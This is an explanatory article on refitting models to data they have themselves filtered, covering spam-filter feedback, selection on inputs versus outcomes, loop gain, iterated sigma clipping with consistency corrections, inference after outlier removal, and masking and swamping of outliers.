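# Refitting Reward Models and Detectors on Data They Have Already Filtered

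## What it means to refit a model on data it has filtered

In a refit loop, engineers fit a model to data, use it to select which new data to keep, flag or label, and then fit it again to what it selected. Statisticians run such loops when they discard outliers and re-estimate, and banks do when they learn about repayment only from the customers they lent to. Companies that train large language models run them too. An early mistake persists permanently in some of these loops but disappears within a few rounds in others.

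An e-mail provider might train each new version of its spam filter only on the messages that the current version delivered. The filter is a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes. It computes a score from a message's features, such as its words and sender, and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers fit, or train, the filter by adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs match known answers, called labels, as closely as possible. Here the labels come from users. Blocking a good message is a false positive, and delivering spam is a false negative. Recall is the share of all spam that the filter blocks.

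Suppose that 1,000 messages arrive, 200 of them spam, and the filter blocks 160 of the spam messages (a recall of 80%) and 10 good ones. The next version trains on the 830 delivered messages, of which 40 are spam. That is under 5%, compared with 20% of the incoming mail. The training data include none of the spam that the filter caught and none of the good mail that it wrongly blocked. If the next version stops catching ordinary spam, that spam reaches inboxes, users report it, and a later version has examples again. But nobody sees the 10 good messages, so no later label shows that blocking mail like them was a mistake.

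Real filters learn from more than delivered mail, but they have a related difficulty. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe how Google trained its mail filter on user reports, although many users seldom or never report anything and many hardly ever open the spam folder. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, careless sampling can put most of that campaign into the training data as good mail. The engineers used heuristics to counter this but do not describe them. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) treats the more extreme case in which users never check the mail marked as spam, so the labels are one-sided, existing only for mail the filter delivered.

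### The loop in symbols

Write x for an item's features, y for its label or outcome, and θₜ for the model's parameters in round t. One round runs as follows:

- **Selection rule:** s(x, y; θₜ) equals 1 for an item that the current model selects and 0 for any other.
- **Selected data:** Sₜ is the set of items (xᵢ, yᵢ) for which s(xᵢ, yᵢ; θₜ) = 1.
- **Refit:** θₜ₊₁ is the value of θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over Sₜ.

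The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. For the spam filter, s equals 1 when the score is at or below the threshold. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) notes that a uniform threshold is the simplest decision rule. For an analyst who discards outliers, s equals 1 when y is close enough to the current fit's prediction. Some engineers pool the selected data from all earlier rounds, and in some loops the model also supplies the label, which is then called a pseudo-label.

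We compare the parameters fitted in round t, θₜ, with θ*, the parameters that the same fitting method would return from unlimited data on the target population, which is all the items the model has to work on. The error in round t is eₜ = θₜ − θ*. The most important property of any refit loop is how much of eₜ carries over into eₜ₊₁.

Language-model training often uses a policy, which produces outputs, and a reward model, which scores them. Developers fit the reward model to people's judgements about which of several outputs is better, then train the policy to get high scores. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect the next judgements on the new policy's outputs and repeat the procedure. The reward model therefore helps select its own next training data indirectly, by influencing what the policy writes.

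### Selection on inputs and selection on outcomes

The effect of a selection rule on a fit can vary greatly with whether the rule depends on the outcome, y. In *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, Winship and Mare (1992) explain this with a regression of income on education in a sample of only people who earn less than $15,000.

In an invented example, average income is $8,000 for people with 8 years of schooling, $12,000 for 12 years and $16,000 for 16 years, so each year adds $1,000. Within each group, a third of the people earn $4,000 less than the group's average, a third earn the average, and a third earn $4,000 more. Dropping everyone with 16 years of schooling is selection on inputs. The remaining averages still lie on the original line, with a slope of $1,000 a year.

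If we instead drop everyone who earns $15,000 or more, the 8-year group keeps all its members and its average of $8,000. The 12-year group loses its top third, and its average falls to $10,000. Only the lowest third of the 16-year group remains, with an average of $12,000. Because of this selection on outcomes, the fitted line now rises by $500 per year of education, half the true slope. As Winship and Mare put it, the ceiling in effect selects on the error of the regression, the gap between a person's income and the expected income at that education. It removes more of the positive errors as education rises, so the remaining errors correlate negatively with education, which violates an assumption of ordinary least squares. With several predictors, the bias can go in either direction.

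The distortion can be large in practice. Winship and Mare report that studies of students within colleges found that scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, only weakly predicted who graduates. An analysis that modelled application, admission and attendance together with graduation found that the scores were a strong predictor.

Selection on inputs leaves the slope unchanged only if the model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the true relation. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the model is a straight line. Fitted to x-values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best line has slope 2 and predicts 3.3 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. Fitted only to values between 0 and 1, it has slope 1 and predicts 1.8 at x = 2. The slope changed even though the selection used only x. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) states the general result that the least-squares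 slope depends on the distribution of the predictors if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) attributes the problem to the combination of a misspecified model and random predictors, because the fit then depends on where the predictors fall. If the rule also selects on outcomes, both kinds of selection distort a misspecified model's fit.

*Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range of predictors, because approximations work better over narrow ranges. A refit loop that narrows its own data can therefore improve the apparent fit while the model gets worse for the whole population.

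Researchers disagree about how much this matters for large modern models. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that models with enormous numbers of parameters are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, and they prove that the ordinary unweighted fit is optimal up to a constant factor in the well-specified case. (Covariate shift means that the distribution of x differs between training and use while the relation of y to x stays the same, as happens when selection depends only on the inputs.) Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, agree that flexibility brings a model closer to that case, but point out that flexible models can still be wrong, for example when the model class consists of smooth functions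 and the true function is not smooth. They show that when the flexible regression method they study is misspecified, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training region, which may not be the best one for the region of use. Their caution seems safer to follow in a refit loop, where selection repeats and a small misfit can affect it more than once.

The kind of selection is also easy to misjudge. If a spam filter blocks mail partly on the sender's reputation, and the next model does not see that reputation, then the filter has removed more spam than good mail among messages that look alike to the next model. For that model, this is selection on outcomes. Refitting to the same data set makes the kinds of selection even harder to distinguish, because θₜ already reflects the outcomes of the items it now selects.

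### The argument that refitting does harm

The case against refit loops usually comes in an informal version. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Selection depends on the current fit.
2. The selected data differ from the target population in the quantity that the model estimates.
3. The refit does not correct for that difference.
4. The new fit makes the next selection.

The conclusion is that the error in one fit persists or grows in later fits. The argument fails for any system where one of the premises is false.

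The selection of training data can be independent of the fitted model. If an email provider asks users to label a random sample of incoming mail, regardless of what the filter did with it, and trains only on that sample, there is no feedback loop.

The selected data may differ from the population in ways that do not matter. The standard case is a correctly specified model with selection on inputs, which the result of Ge and colleagues covers. Selection still reduces precision, though. Their bound on the extra prediction error is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training items and I_S and I_T measure how much information an item carries about the parameters in the training data and in the target population. The bound becomes large if the selected data contain little information about parameters that matter for prediction in the target population.

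If the training data differ from the target population in a way that matters, the refit may correct for the difference. Importance weighting multiplies each item's loss by w(x), the density of x in the target population divided by its density in the training data. A kind of message that gets through one time in ten receives ten times the weight of a kind that always gets through. Weighting can't correct for a kind that never gets through, because the training data contain no examples of it, so it is very useful to give every kind of item a small chance of selection. Correcting for selection on outcomes requires a model of the selection itself. Winship and Mare warn that the most widely used of these corrections, the two-stage estimator of the economist James Heckman, may be sensitive to violations of its assumptions about how selection occurs.

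Finally, the new fit may never be used to select data. An analyst who removes outliers once, refits and stops may have a biased estimate, but there is no further round for that bias to affect.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. They show that an error in one fit can influence the next, but not how much of the error carries over, and that amount determines whether the error persists or grows.

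### Loop gain

The loop gain g is the share of the current fit's error that passes into the next fit. In the simplest case, eₜ₊₁ = g·eₜ, where eₜ is the error after round t. With a gain of 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 1 in three rounds. With a gain of 1 it stays at 8, and with a gain of 1.5 it grows to 27. A model with many parameters can have a different gain in each direction, so one mistake can fade while another lasts.

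For example, an analyst who wants the mean of a population keeps only the points in a window extending a fixed distance k on either side of the current estimate, then takes their mean as the next estimate. All four premises hold, because the analyst selects on outcomes, uses a rule that depends on the current fit, makes no correction, and repeats the process. If the current estimate is slightly too high, the window takes in a thin strip of points at its upper edge and loses one at its lower edge. If the population is symmetric about its mean, the gain for small errors equals the density of points at the window's edge divided by the average density inside it.

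The same selection rule can correct a wrong estimate, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the population. With normally distributed data, the gain is about 0.23 when k is two standard deviations, so the loop corrects itself quickly, and about 0.71 when k is one standard deviation. If the points lie evenly over a wide range, the gain is exactly 1, because the mean of the points in each window is at its centre, and a wrong estimate stays where it is. If the population forms two clusters with a trough between them, and the window around the true mean reaches up their slopes, the gain exceeds 1 and the estimate moves further and further towards one cluster.

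A loop can also introduce error into a correct fit. The error then follows eₜ₊₁ = g·eₜ + b, where b is the bias that selection adds even to a perfect fit. If the gain g is constant and between 0 and 1, the error settles at b/(1 − g). Skewed data produce such a bias. For example, an analyst might estimate the mean of an exponential population by repeatedly averaging only the values within 0.5 of the current estimate. If the true mean is 1 and the analyst starts there, the first refit gives 0.92 and further rounds lower the estimate until it settles at about 0.37, so a stable estimate is not evidence of a correct one.

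Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove a result that helps distinguish an error that persists from one that grows. Their learner accepts items whose predicted value reaches a cutoff, sees labels only for those items, and refits after each round. The model is correctly specified and even starts from a random sample. One item in ten is of a type that shares no features with the rest, and its true value lies just above the cutoff. With constant probability, noise in the starting sample pushes the estimate for that type below the cutoff. The learner may then never accept the type again, so it gets no new labels to correct the estimate. The gain in this case is 1, meaning the error stays the same size from round to round. An estimate that is too high does not get stuck, because the learner keeps accepting the type and seeing its labels.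 The expected total loss still rises in proportion to the number of rounds, because the learner goes on rejecting items it should accept, so someone who tracked only that total could mistake a constant error for a growing one.

The result also shows that the second premise has to extend beyond the kind of item the learner sees. The labels for that kind are accurate, and the damage comes from another kind, about which the selected data contain no information.

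### Loops that change the data and loops that change the world

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the feedback loops in automated decision-making by the part of the system that a decision affects. In a machine learning (ML) model feedback loop, the decision changes the training or validation data for future predictions. Hiring algorithms, for example, learn only about the skills of the people the company hired. If cases enter the data regardless of the decision, there is no such loop, however often engineers retrain the model. The other four categories cover decisions that change the people themselves or what anyone can measure about them.

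The same work includes a simulation in which a recommender system decides whether to show one item to each of 1,000 users in two groups, and retrains as it goes:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Outcome in the simulation of Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ML model | Which labelled cases enter the data | Prediction error vanishes quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Sampling | Who remains in the pool of users | One group shrinks from 504 users to 89 in 10,000 steps |
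| Individual | People's own traits or opinions | Opinions polarise |
| Feature | The measurements that describe people | An initial measurement bias disappears |
| Outcome | The result itself, before anyone records it | Predictions settle about 0.2 away from users' true interest |

A refit loop, as defined above, is essentially the ML model loop. It differs from loops in which a model's predictions change the outcomes being predicted, and the difference affects what outside information can reveal. When a bank refuses a loan and so never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, θ* does not change, and approving a random sample of applicants could reveal it. When the bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants its model considers risky, and the rate pushes some of them into default, the prediction has helped to make itself true. A random sample of those loans would measure the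 defaults correctly but would not show that the rate had caused some of them. Several loops can operate in one system, as in lending.

In the ML model row, the slow correction came from noise. The system started with a useless model and added a user's response to its data only if it had recommended the item to that user. Most members of the less interested group fell below the threshold, but measurement noise lifted a few above it, and the model gradually learned about the rest of the group from their responses. With more exact measurement, fewer would have passed. This toy simulation with synthetic users shows only that such a loop can correct itself.

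Pagan and colleagues also advise against classifying loops simply as positive (amplifying) or negative (dampening). Positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems. In nonlinear systems, saturation can halt the growth, as when a spam filter already blocks all mail. Similarly, a gain above 1 describes the loop's behaviour only near the current fit.

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) are less careful in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They adopt the ML model category and write that adding users' feedback to the training data amplifies representation bias, the failure of the data to represent the population. In the simulation above, retraining reduced that bias, though much more slowly for one group. Evidence from systems followed through repeated retraining is scarce. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers for methods of reducing bias in such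 loops that had been tested over several rounds or on live users. They found 24, of which 22 concern recommender systems.

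## Trimming and refitting: how the estimated spread shrinks

There is little evidence from repeated retraining of deployed systems, but statisticians can calculate the effect of each round of repeated outlier removal. An analyst estimates the mean and standard deviation of a set of measurements, drops the points that lie too many standard deviations from the mean, and estimates both again from the remaining points. Astronomers call this sigma clipping and use it, for example, to keep cosmic rays and neighbouring stars out of measurements of background brightness. Maples, Reichart and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Chauvenet Outlier Rejection*, describe it as the most common way of handling outliers in astronomy.

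The scientific Python packages SciPy and Astropy both provide this loop. By default, SciPy's version drops points more than four standard deviations from the mean and repeats until no points lie outside that range. Astropy's *FittingWithOutlierRemoval* alternates between removing outliers and refitting a curve, by default for at most three rounds.

Trimming selects on outcomes, because a point's distance from the fit depends on its measured value. This causes a bias even in data without outliers. Some good points lie far from the mean, and removing them lowers the estimated spread. The cut-off is a multiple of that estimate, so it moves inwards and removes more good points in the next round.

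### The recursion on clean data

Suppose the data are a very large sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst's current estimate of the standard deviation is s. The analyst cuts at c estimated standard deviations, keeping the points between −a and a, where a = cs. The standard normal density is φ, and its cumulative distribution function is Φ. The data are symmetric about 0, so trimming leaves the mean at 0 and changes only the spread.

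The new variance is the integral of x²φ(x) from −a to a, divided by the share of points kept, which is 2Φ(a) − 1. Integration by parts gives 2Φ(a) − 1 − 2aφ(a) for the integral. The new estimate s′ therefore satisfies

s′² = 1 − 2aφ(a)/(2Φ(a) − 1), with a = cs.

Suppose that the sample contains no outliers, c = 2, and the first estimate is exactly right, s = 1. The first cut removes 4.6% of the points, and the estimate falls to 0.880. The second cut is therefore at 1.76, and the estimate falls to 0.822. A third cut lowers it to 0.789, and with further cuts it settles near 0.726. The cut-off is then 1.45 true standard deviations from the mean, and the analyst has discarded about 14.7% of the sample.

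| Cut-off c | Good points beyond c true standard deviations | Estimate after one round | Estimate in the end | Good points dropped in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.31% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.955 | 0.937 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.880 | 0.726 | 14.7% |
| 1.8 | 7.2% | 0.833 | 0.42 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.743 | 0 | Nearly all |

In the notation eₜ₊₁ = g·eₜ + b, the estimate's first fall, from 1 to 0.880, is the bias b that selection adds to a perfect fit. With c = 2, the loop gain g starts at about 0.41. If the gain stayed there, the error would settle at around −0.2. But it rises as the window narrows, to about 0.71 at the final estimate, so the error reaches −0.27.

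With c = 1.5, there is no positive value at which the estimate can settle. Such a value exists only when c is above √3, about 1.732. This threshold comes from the shape of the normal curve near its peak. Over a very narrow window the curve is almost flat, so the kept points are spread almost evenly between −cs and cs, and their standard deviation, which is the next estimate s′, is close to cs/√3. Because the curve falls away from the centre, the kept points are always slightly more concentrated than evenly spread ones, so s′ is always below cs/√3. If c is √3 or less, each estimate is therefore smaller than the one before, and the sequence goes to zero. If c is above √3, the ratio s′/s is above 1 when s is tiny and below 1 when s = 1. The ratio falls steadily as s increases, so it equals 1 at exactly one value in between, where the estimate settles.

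SciPy's documentation includes an example of the collapse, though it isn't labelled as one. The data are 31 points evenly spaced between 9.5 and 10.5, plus five spread from 0 to 20. With a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations, the function discards 32 of the 36 points and reports a standard deviation of 0.024 for the remaining four, compared with about 0.30 for the 31 evenly spaced points. The loop stops there only because so few points are left that none lies 1.5 standard deviations from their mean. In a second example, with a cut-off of 1.8, the function removes three distant points and keeps all 11 evenly spaced ones.

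The reported spread also depends on when the loop stops. *GNU Astronomy Utilities*, the Gnuastro manual, describes two common stopping rules: stop after a fixed number of clips, or stop once the relative change in the standard deviation falls below a tolerance. It notes that each clip can only lower the standard deviation or leave it unchanged. On the clean data above, with c = 2, a tolerance of 0.2 would stop the loop after one clip, at 0.880, because the first change is 14%. Three rounds, the default maximum in Astropy's routine, would give 0.789 if the user's outlier rule made one cut per round. Running to convergence gives 0.726, the least accurate of the three estimates.

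Novoselac, Katic and colleagues (2024), in *The Fixed Point Iterations Method for the Contraction Mapping*, ran the same recursion numerically, starting from a wrong mean and a wrong standard deviation. For every cut-off they show, the change from one round to the next tends to zero, but the estimates approach the true values only as the cut-off becomes large.

### Dropping a fixed share each round

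Some analysts set a quota instead of a distance and drop, say, the 1% of remaining points furthest from the mean in each round. There is always a furthest 1%, so this rule never runs out of points to remove. After 20 rounds, 81.8% (0.99²⁰) of the sample remains, and the standard deviation of clean normal data has fallen to 0.68 of its original value. After 69 rounds, half the sample is gone. A distance rule with c = 3 would have stopped almost at once on the same data.

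The trouble comes from applying the quota to the survivors of the previous round. If the analyst goes back to the full sample each time and keeps the 99% of points closest to the latest fit, the share discarded stays at 1% however many rounds there are, although the kept points can change from round to round.

### The consistency correction

The spread shrinks for a predictable reason, so an analyst who knows the shape of the distribution can undo the shrinkage. Johansen and Nielsen (2014), in *Outlier detection algorithms for least squares time series regression*, review the theory for a regression yᵢ = β′xᵢ + εᵢ, in which the errors εᵢ have standard deviation σ and, after division by σ, a known symmetric density f. Estimating a mean is the simplest case. They define

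- ψ, the probability that an error lies within c true standard deviations of zero,
- τ, the integral of u²f(u) from −c to c,
- ς² = τ/ψ, the variance of the scaled errors that lie inside the cut-off.

The last quantity, ς², is the consistency correction. In each round the analyst fits the regression to the kept points and divides the variance of their residuals (the gaps between observed and fitted values) by ς². For normal errors τ = ψ − 2cf(c), which at c = 2 gives ψ = 0.954, τ = 0.739 and ς² = 0.774. The square root of 0.774 is 0.880, the value to which the uncorrected estimate fell after one round. Dividing by ς² therefore restores the estimate to 1, and the next cut-off stays where it was.

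The correction also removes the collapse at low cut-offs. For tiny s, the corrected estimate grows by a factor of c/(√3·ς) in each round. This factor exceeds 1 for every c because points inside the cut-off are more concentrated than evenly spread ones. With c = 2 and a starting estimate of 0.5, half the true value, the next four estimates are 0.61, 0.73, 0.83 and 0.90.

That recovery requires the analyst to test every point again in each round, including those dropped earlier, as Johansen and Nielsen's algorithm does. SciPy's function never restores a dropped point. If a bad early estimate makes the first window too narrow, the good points outside it stay excluded, even if the analyst rescales the spread of the remaining points.

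The correction depends on how heavy the missing tails were, which the points between −1.45 and 1.45 don't show. The analyst therefore assumes f, and the correction will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

### Why the starting error fades

Once the correction has removed the bias b, what matters is the gain. Johansen and Nielsen give it for both quantities that the loop estimates. In large samples, one round changes the errors as follows:

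- new error in β = (2cf(c)/ψ) × old error in β + a sampling term,
- new error in σ = (ζ/(2τ)) × old error in σ + a sampling term,

where ζ = 2c(c² − ς²)f(c). The sampling terms depend on the data and the cut-off, and don't involve the starting estimates.

The first factor is the gain for the fixed window described earlier, about 0.23 at c = 2. The second factor arises in a similar way, because a slightly high estimate of σ makes the window admit an extra strip of points at each edge. Their squared errors are near c², well above the average ς² inside the window, so they raise the next estimate. This factor is about 0.47 at c = 2, so an error in the spread lasts longer than an error in the mean.

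Both factors are below 1 for normal errors and for t-distributed errors, which have heavier tails. With c = 2, five rounds leave 0.06% of the original error in β and 2.3% of that in σ. The sampling term K is added again in each round and, like the bias b, builds up to K/(1 − g). Johansen and Nielsen prove that the iterated estimates converge to this fixed point from any starting estimates the theorem allows.

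Here the effect of an earlier fit's error soon fades with refitting, but sampling noise remains after convergence. For normal errors, the variance of the final estimate of β is 1/τ times that of ordinary least squares. If the data contain no outliers, trimming is unnecessary and increases the variance by 35% with c = 2 and by about 9% with c = 2.58.

Jiao and Nielsen (2016) prove in *Asymptotic Analysis of Iterated 1-step Huber-skip M-estimators with Varying Cut-offs* that the convergence holds simultaneously for all cut-offs above any fixed positive value. An analyst can therefore raise the cut-off as the sample grows, as good practice often requires.

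### The gauge

The gauge is the expected share of points that a procedure declares outliers when there are none. Analysts can choose c by deciding what share of good points they are willing to lose and then working out the cut-off. For normal errors, a gauge of 5% corresponds to c = 1.96 and a gauge of 1% to c = 2.58. Johansen and Nielsen show that, with the consistency correction, the gauge stays at its intended value in large samples through any number of rounds. The uncorrected loop with c = 2 has an intended gauge of 4.6% but an actual gauge of 14.7%.

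In any sample, the share of false outliers varies around the gauge. Johansen and Nielsen calculate that with 100 observations and a gauge of 5%, finding eight or nine outliers in clean data would not be unusual. They use a standard deviation of about two percentage points, but their table implies 3.1 points for the fully iterated loop, so even 11 false outliers would be within two standard deviations of the expected five. They recommend a small gauge.

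A fixed cut-off also removes more good points as the sample grows. Maples and colleagues criticize sigma clipping for this, noting that among 100 measurements a deviation of two standard deviations is expected and one of four is not, but among 10,000 measurements deviations of three are also expected. They build on a criterion that William Chauvenet published in 1863, which rejects a measurement if a normal sample of that size would be expected to contain fewer than 0.5 measurements that extreme. For 100 measurements, the cut-off is 2.81 standard deviations. Under the approximation that Johansen and Nielsen use for such rules, the number of good points rejected from a clean sample follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, so about 39% of clean samples still lose at least one.

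Every method that Maples and colleagues tried, with or without rejection, underestimated the standard deviation in small samples. They simulated 100,000 clean normal samples at each size from 2 to 100, and another 100,000 at size 1,000. They multiply their estimates by correction factors from these simulations, partly because estimates that are too low lead to overaggressive rejection.

Johansen and Nielsen illustrate the corrected loop with 110 days of whiting sales by one wholesaler at New York's Fulton Fish Market. They set the gauge at 1%, fit each half of the sample separately, and use each fit to look for outliers in the other half. This flags seven days. After a refit without those days, only four of them still count as outliers, and after another refit three do. A further round changes nothing, so four of the seven days have returned to the data. The remaining three are Boxing Day,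 Martin Luther King Day and the Wednesday before Easter. Their place in the calendar, which was not used in the fitting, is a reason to treat them separately. The statistical rule alone is less decisive, since it flags only two of the three with a gauge of 0.5% and only one with 0.25%.

### When the assumptions fail

These guarantees apply to data without outliers. They also require independent errors with a known, symmetric, single-peaked density, and predictors whose few extreme values don't dominate the fit. The starting estimates must have estimation errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. Least squares on the full sample meets that condition when the data are clean. It may not when the data are contaminated, and the analyst then needs a robust starting estimate.

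Skewed data violate the symmetry assumption, so trimming biases the mean as well as the spread. In the earlier example of an exponential population with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, repeatedly dropping points beyond three estimated standard deviations and refitting removes only large values, because no values lie below zero. The mean falls to 0.93 after one round and settles at 0.84, with the standard deviation at 0.70 and 5.3% of the points removed. On normal data, the same rule leaves the mean correct and the standard deviation only 1.5% too low. The normal consistency correction helps little here because at c = 3 it raises the standard deviation by only 1.4% and does not directly correct the mean.

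Johansen and Nielsen state that if good errors are asymmetric, cutting them at equal distances on both sides generally biases the estimated location. An analyst who knows the asymmetric density can choose unequal cut-offs to match it. The estimation errors in β and σ then affect each other from round to round, unlike in the symmetric case.

Astronomical images are skewed in this way because stars and galaxies only add light. *Noise Based Detection and Segmentation of Nebulous Objects* (2015) tested clipping on simulated images with a true background of zero.

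Clipping barely corrected the mean and the median, because a galaxy's light fades so gradually into the noise that no cut-off separates the two. According to *Noise Based Detection and Segmentation of Nebulous Objects*, clipping was still very useful for estimating the standard deviation. Before clipping, the estimates in the three examples ranged from 167 to 456 electrons, while the true value was 100.

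### Standard errors and p-values after removal

After removing outliers, analysts usually report a confidence interval or a p-value, and usually compute it as if the remaining points were the original sample. The estimated residual spread is then too small, because the rule removed the largest residuals. The estimate also varies more from sample to sample than the standard formula accounts for, because the set of kept points changes with the data.

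Johansen and Nielsen's variance formulas give the size of the effect. With clean normal data, a large sample and c = 2, the usual 95% interval for the mean covers the true mean about 89% of the time after a single round of trimming. If the analyst iterates the corrected loop to its fixed point but still uses the standard formula for the interval, coverage is about 87%. For the uncorrected loop, which ends with a window of 1.45 standard deviations, it is about 70%. Rescaling the spread only partly fixes the problem. In the corrected loop it raises coverage from 87% to about 92%, and the remaining gap to 95% comes from the extra variability of the estimate.

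Jiao (2026), in *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression*, derives both adjustments for two-stage least squares, a method economists use when a predictor is correlated with the error. The method first predicts that predictor from other variables, called instruments, that are unrelated to the error. Economists often check the results by dropping observations with residuals beyond 1.96 standard deviations and rerunning the regression. Jiao shows that without a correction the estimated error variance is biased downwards however large the sample, and that the variance of the trimmed estimate must be multiplied by a further factor greater than 1. He also gives a formal test of whether the estimates before and after trimming differ by more than chance would explain.

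The adjustments can change a conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues reported in 2019 that democracy raises economic growth, and used trimming at 1.96 to support the finding. With the adjustments, Jiao can no longer reject a zero effect at the 5% level. This does not show that democracy has no effect, and Jiao finds little evidence that it holds growth back. He also rejects equality of the trimmed and untrimmed estimates for most coefficients, so outliers seem to matter in these data.

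Jiao's corrections rely on large samples and a known error distribution. Chen and Bien (2017), in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*, take a different approach to what they call "detect-and-forget", where the analyst uses the same data to choose which points to keep and then to estimate from them. Splitting the sample is the standard remedy in prediction problems, but it doesn't work well here. If the analyst looks for outliers in one half and estimates from the other, any outliers in the second half remain.

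Chen and Bien instead condition on the removal. They consider only data sets in which the same rule would have removed the same points, and work out how the estimate is distributed across them. For normal errors and several common rules, the estimate follows a normal distribution restricted to certain ranges, from which they compute intervals and p-values. One such rule uses Cook's distance, which measures how much the fitted values change when the analyst deletes a point. The method requires an explicit rule, so the distribution may be impossible to obtain if someone removed points by looking at a plot.

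They tested this on simulated data sets of 100 observations, five of them outliers, with 2,000 repetitions per setting. The standard intervals missed their intended 95% coverage, while the corrected ones achieved it and were generally wider. When the true coefficient was zero, the standard test rejected too often, while the corrected tests kept to the 5% rate. The corrected tests had less power, the ability to detect a real effect, and the loss was substantial for the version that does not use an estimated σ.

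In a re-analysis of the Stack Loss data, a widely used set of 21 observations from a chemical plant, removing two observations by Cook's distance gives the air-flow variable a standard p-value of 0.0000077 and a corrected one of 0.345. As the cut-off varies, the corrected value ranges from 0.0003 to 0.345, while the standard one stays below 0.001. Chen and Bien suggest that their exact method may condition on too much information, which would explain its loss of power. A large corrected p-value here is therefore weak evidence that air flow doesn't matter.

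Valid inference therefore requires the analyst to record the removal rule and account for it, either by adjusting the variances or by conditioning on the removal. Neither approach corrects for outliers that the rule misses. If some remain, Chen and Bien's intervals are still valid for the coefficient that best describes the remaining points, but that coefficient can differ from the one in the uncontaminated population.

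## Masking and swamping

The guarantees for the corrected trimming loop assume clean data, but analysts trim because they suspect outliers. Outliers distort the mean and standard deviation that the analyst uses to find them. Masking occurs when they distort the fit so much that some or all of them go undetected. Swamping occurs when they distort the fit or the test so much that the procedure labels good points as outliers.

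Both terms come from work on testing for several outliers in one sample. Fieller (1976), in *Some Problems Related to the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, cites a 1936 discussion of masking and names swamping as its counterpart.

A masked outlier is a false negative and a swamped point is a false positive, but most such errors have other causes. Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, use the two terms only for mistakes that the outliers themselves cause. In a simulation, where the outliers are known, you can check for this by deleting the other outliers, refitting, and testing the point again. If the procedure now flags a missed outlier, the others were masking it. If it no longer flags a good point, the others were swamping it. An outlier only 2.5 true standard deviations from the mean is an ordinary false negative at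 a cut-off of three, because it would be missed whatever the other points were. The gauge measures only ordinary false positives, because it describes data without outliers. A procedure can therefore have exactly the intended gauge and still be very prone to masking and swamping.

### How far away an outlier can appear

Suppose that a share ε of a large data set lies at a single distant point d, and that the good points have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overall mean is εd. The overall variance is (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)d², where the first term comes from the spread of the good points and the second from the gap between the two groups. The cluster's standardised distance, which is its distance from the mean in estimated standard deviations, is therefore

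z = (1 − ε)d / √((1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)d²).

As d grows, the numerator and the denominator both become proportional to d, and z approaches √((1 − ε)/ε) from below. With ε = 0.1, this limit is 3. A rule that flags points more than three standard deviations from the mean therefore never flags a cluster at one point that makes up 10% or more of the data, however far away it lies.

Smaller clusters can also escape if they are close enough. Solving z > c for d shows that a cut-off of c flags the cluster only if d exceeds c/√(1 − ε(1 + c²)). For c = 3, this gives:

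| Share of the data in the cluster | Distance beyond which the rule flags it, in true standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 4.2 |
| 8% | 6.7 |
| 9% | 9.5 |
| 9.9% | 30 |
| 10% or more | Never |

A higher cut-off makes masking easier. At four standard deviations, SciPy's default, a cluster containing 5.9% of the data is enough. Outliers split evenly between the two sides need a slightly larger share than a one-sided cluster at the same cut-off (11.1% at three standard deviations), because they inflate the spread without moving the mean.

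When a cluster lies at a single point, repeated clipping removes either all of the error or none of it. If 9% of the data lie 10 standard deviations away, the first round removes the whole cluster and the next fit is correct. If 10% lie there, the mean is too high by 1, the estimated standard deviation is 3.15, and the cluster's standardised distance is 2.86. The rule then removes nothing, so the next fit is identical and the loop gain is 1. A more spread-out cluster is easier to remove. If 12% of the data form a cluster centred at 6, with the same spread as the good points, the first round removes about a tenth of it and further rounds remove nearly all the rest.

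In small samples, even one outlier can mask itself. Suppose n − 1 points are at 0 and one is at d. The mean is d/n, so the outlier lies d(n − 1)/n from it. The squared deviations add up to d²(n − 1)/n, and dividing by n − 1 gives a sample variance of d²/n. The standardised distance is therefore (n − 1)/√n, and spreading out the other points can only reduce it. Fieller uses the same limit in a different scaling. For n = 10 the limit is 2.85, so a sample of 10 can never contain a 3-sigma outlier, however extreme the value. A 3-sigma outlier requires at least 11 points, and a 4-sigma outlier requires at least 18.

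### Good points with large residuals

A distant cluster rarely swamps good points when the analyst is only estimating a mean. If the cluster holds less than half of the data, the centre of the good points stays within one estimated standard deviation of the overall mean. Swamping is more likely in regression, where a distant cluster can more easily tilt the fitted line.

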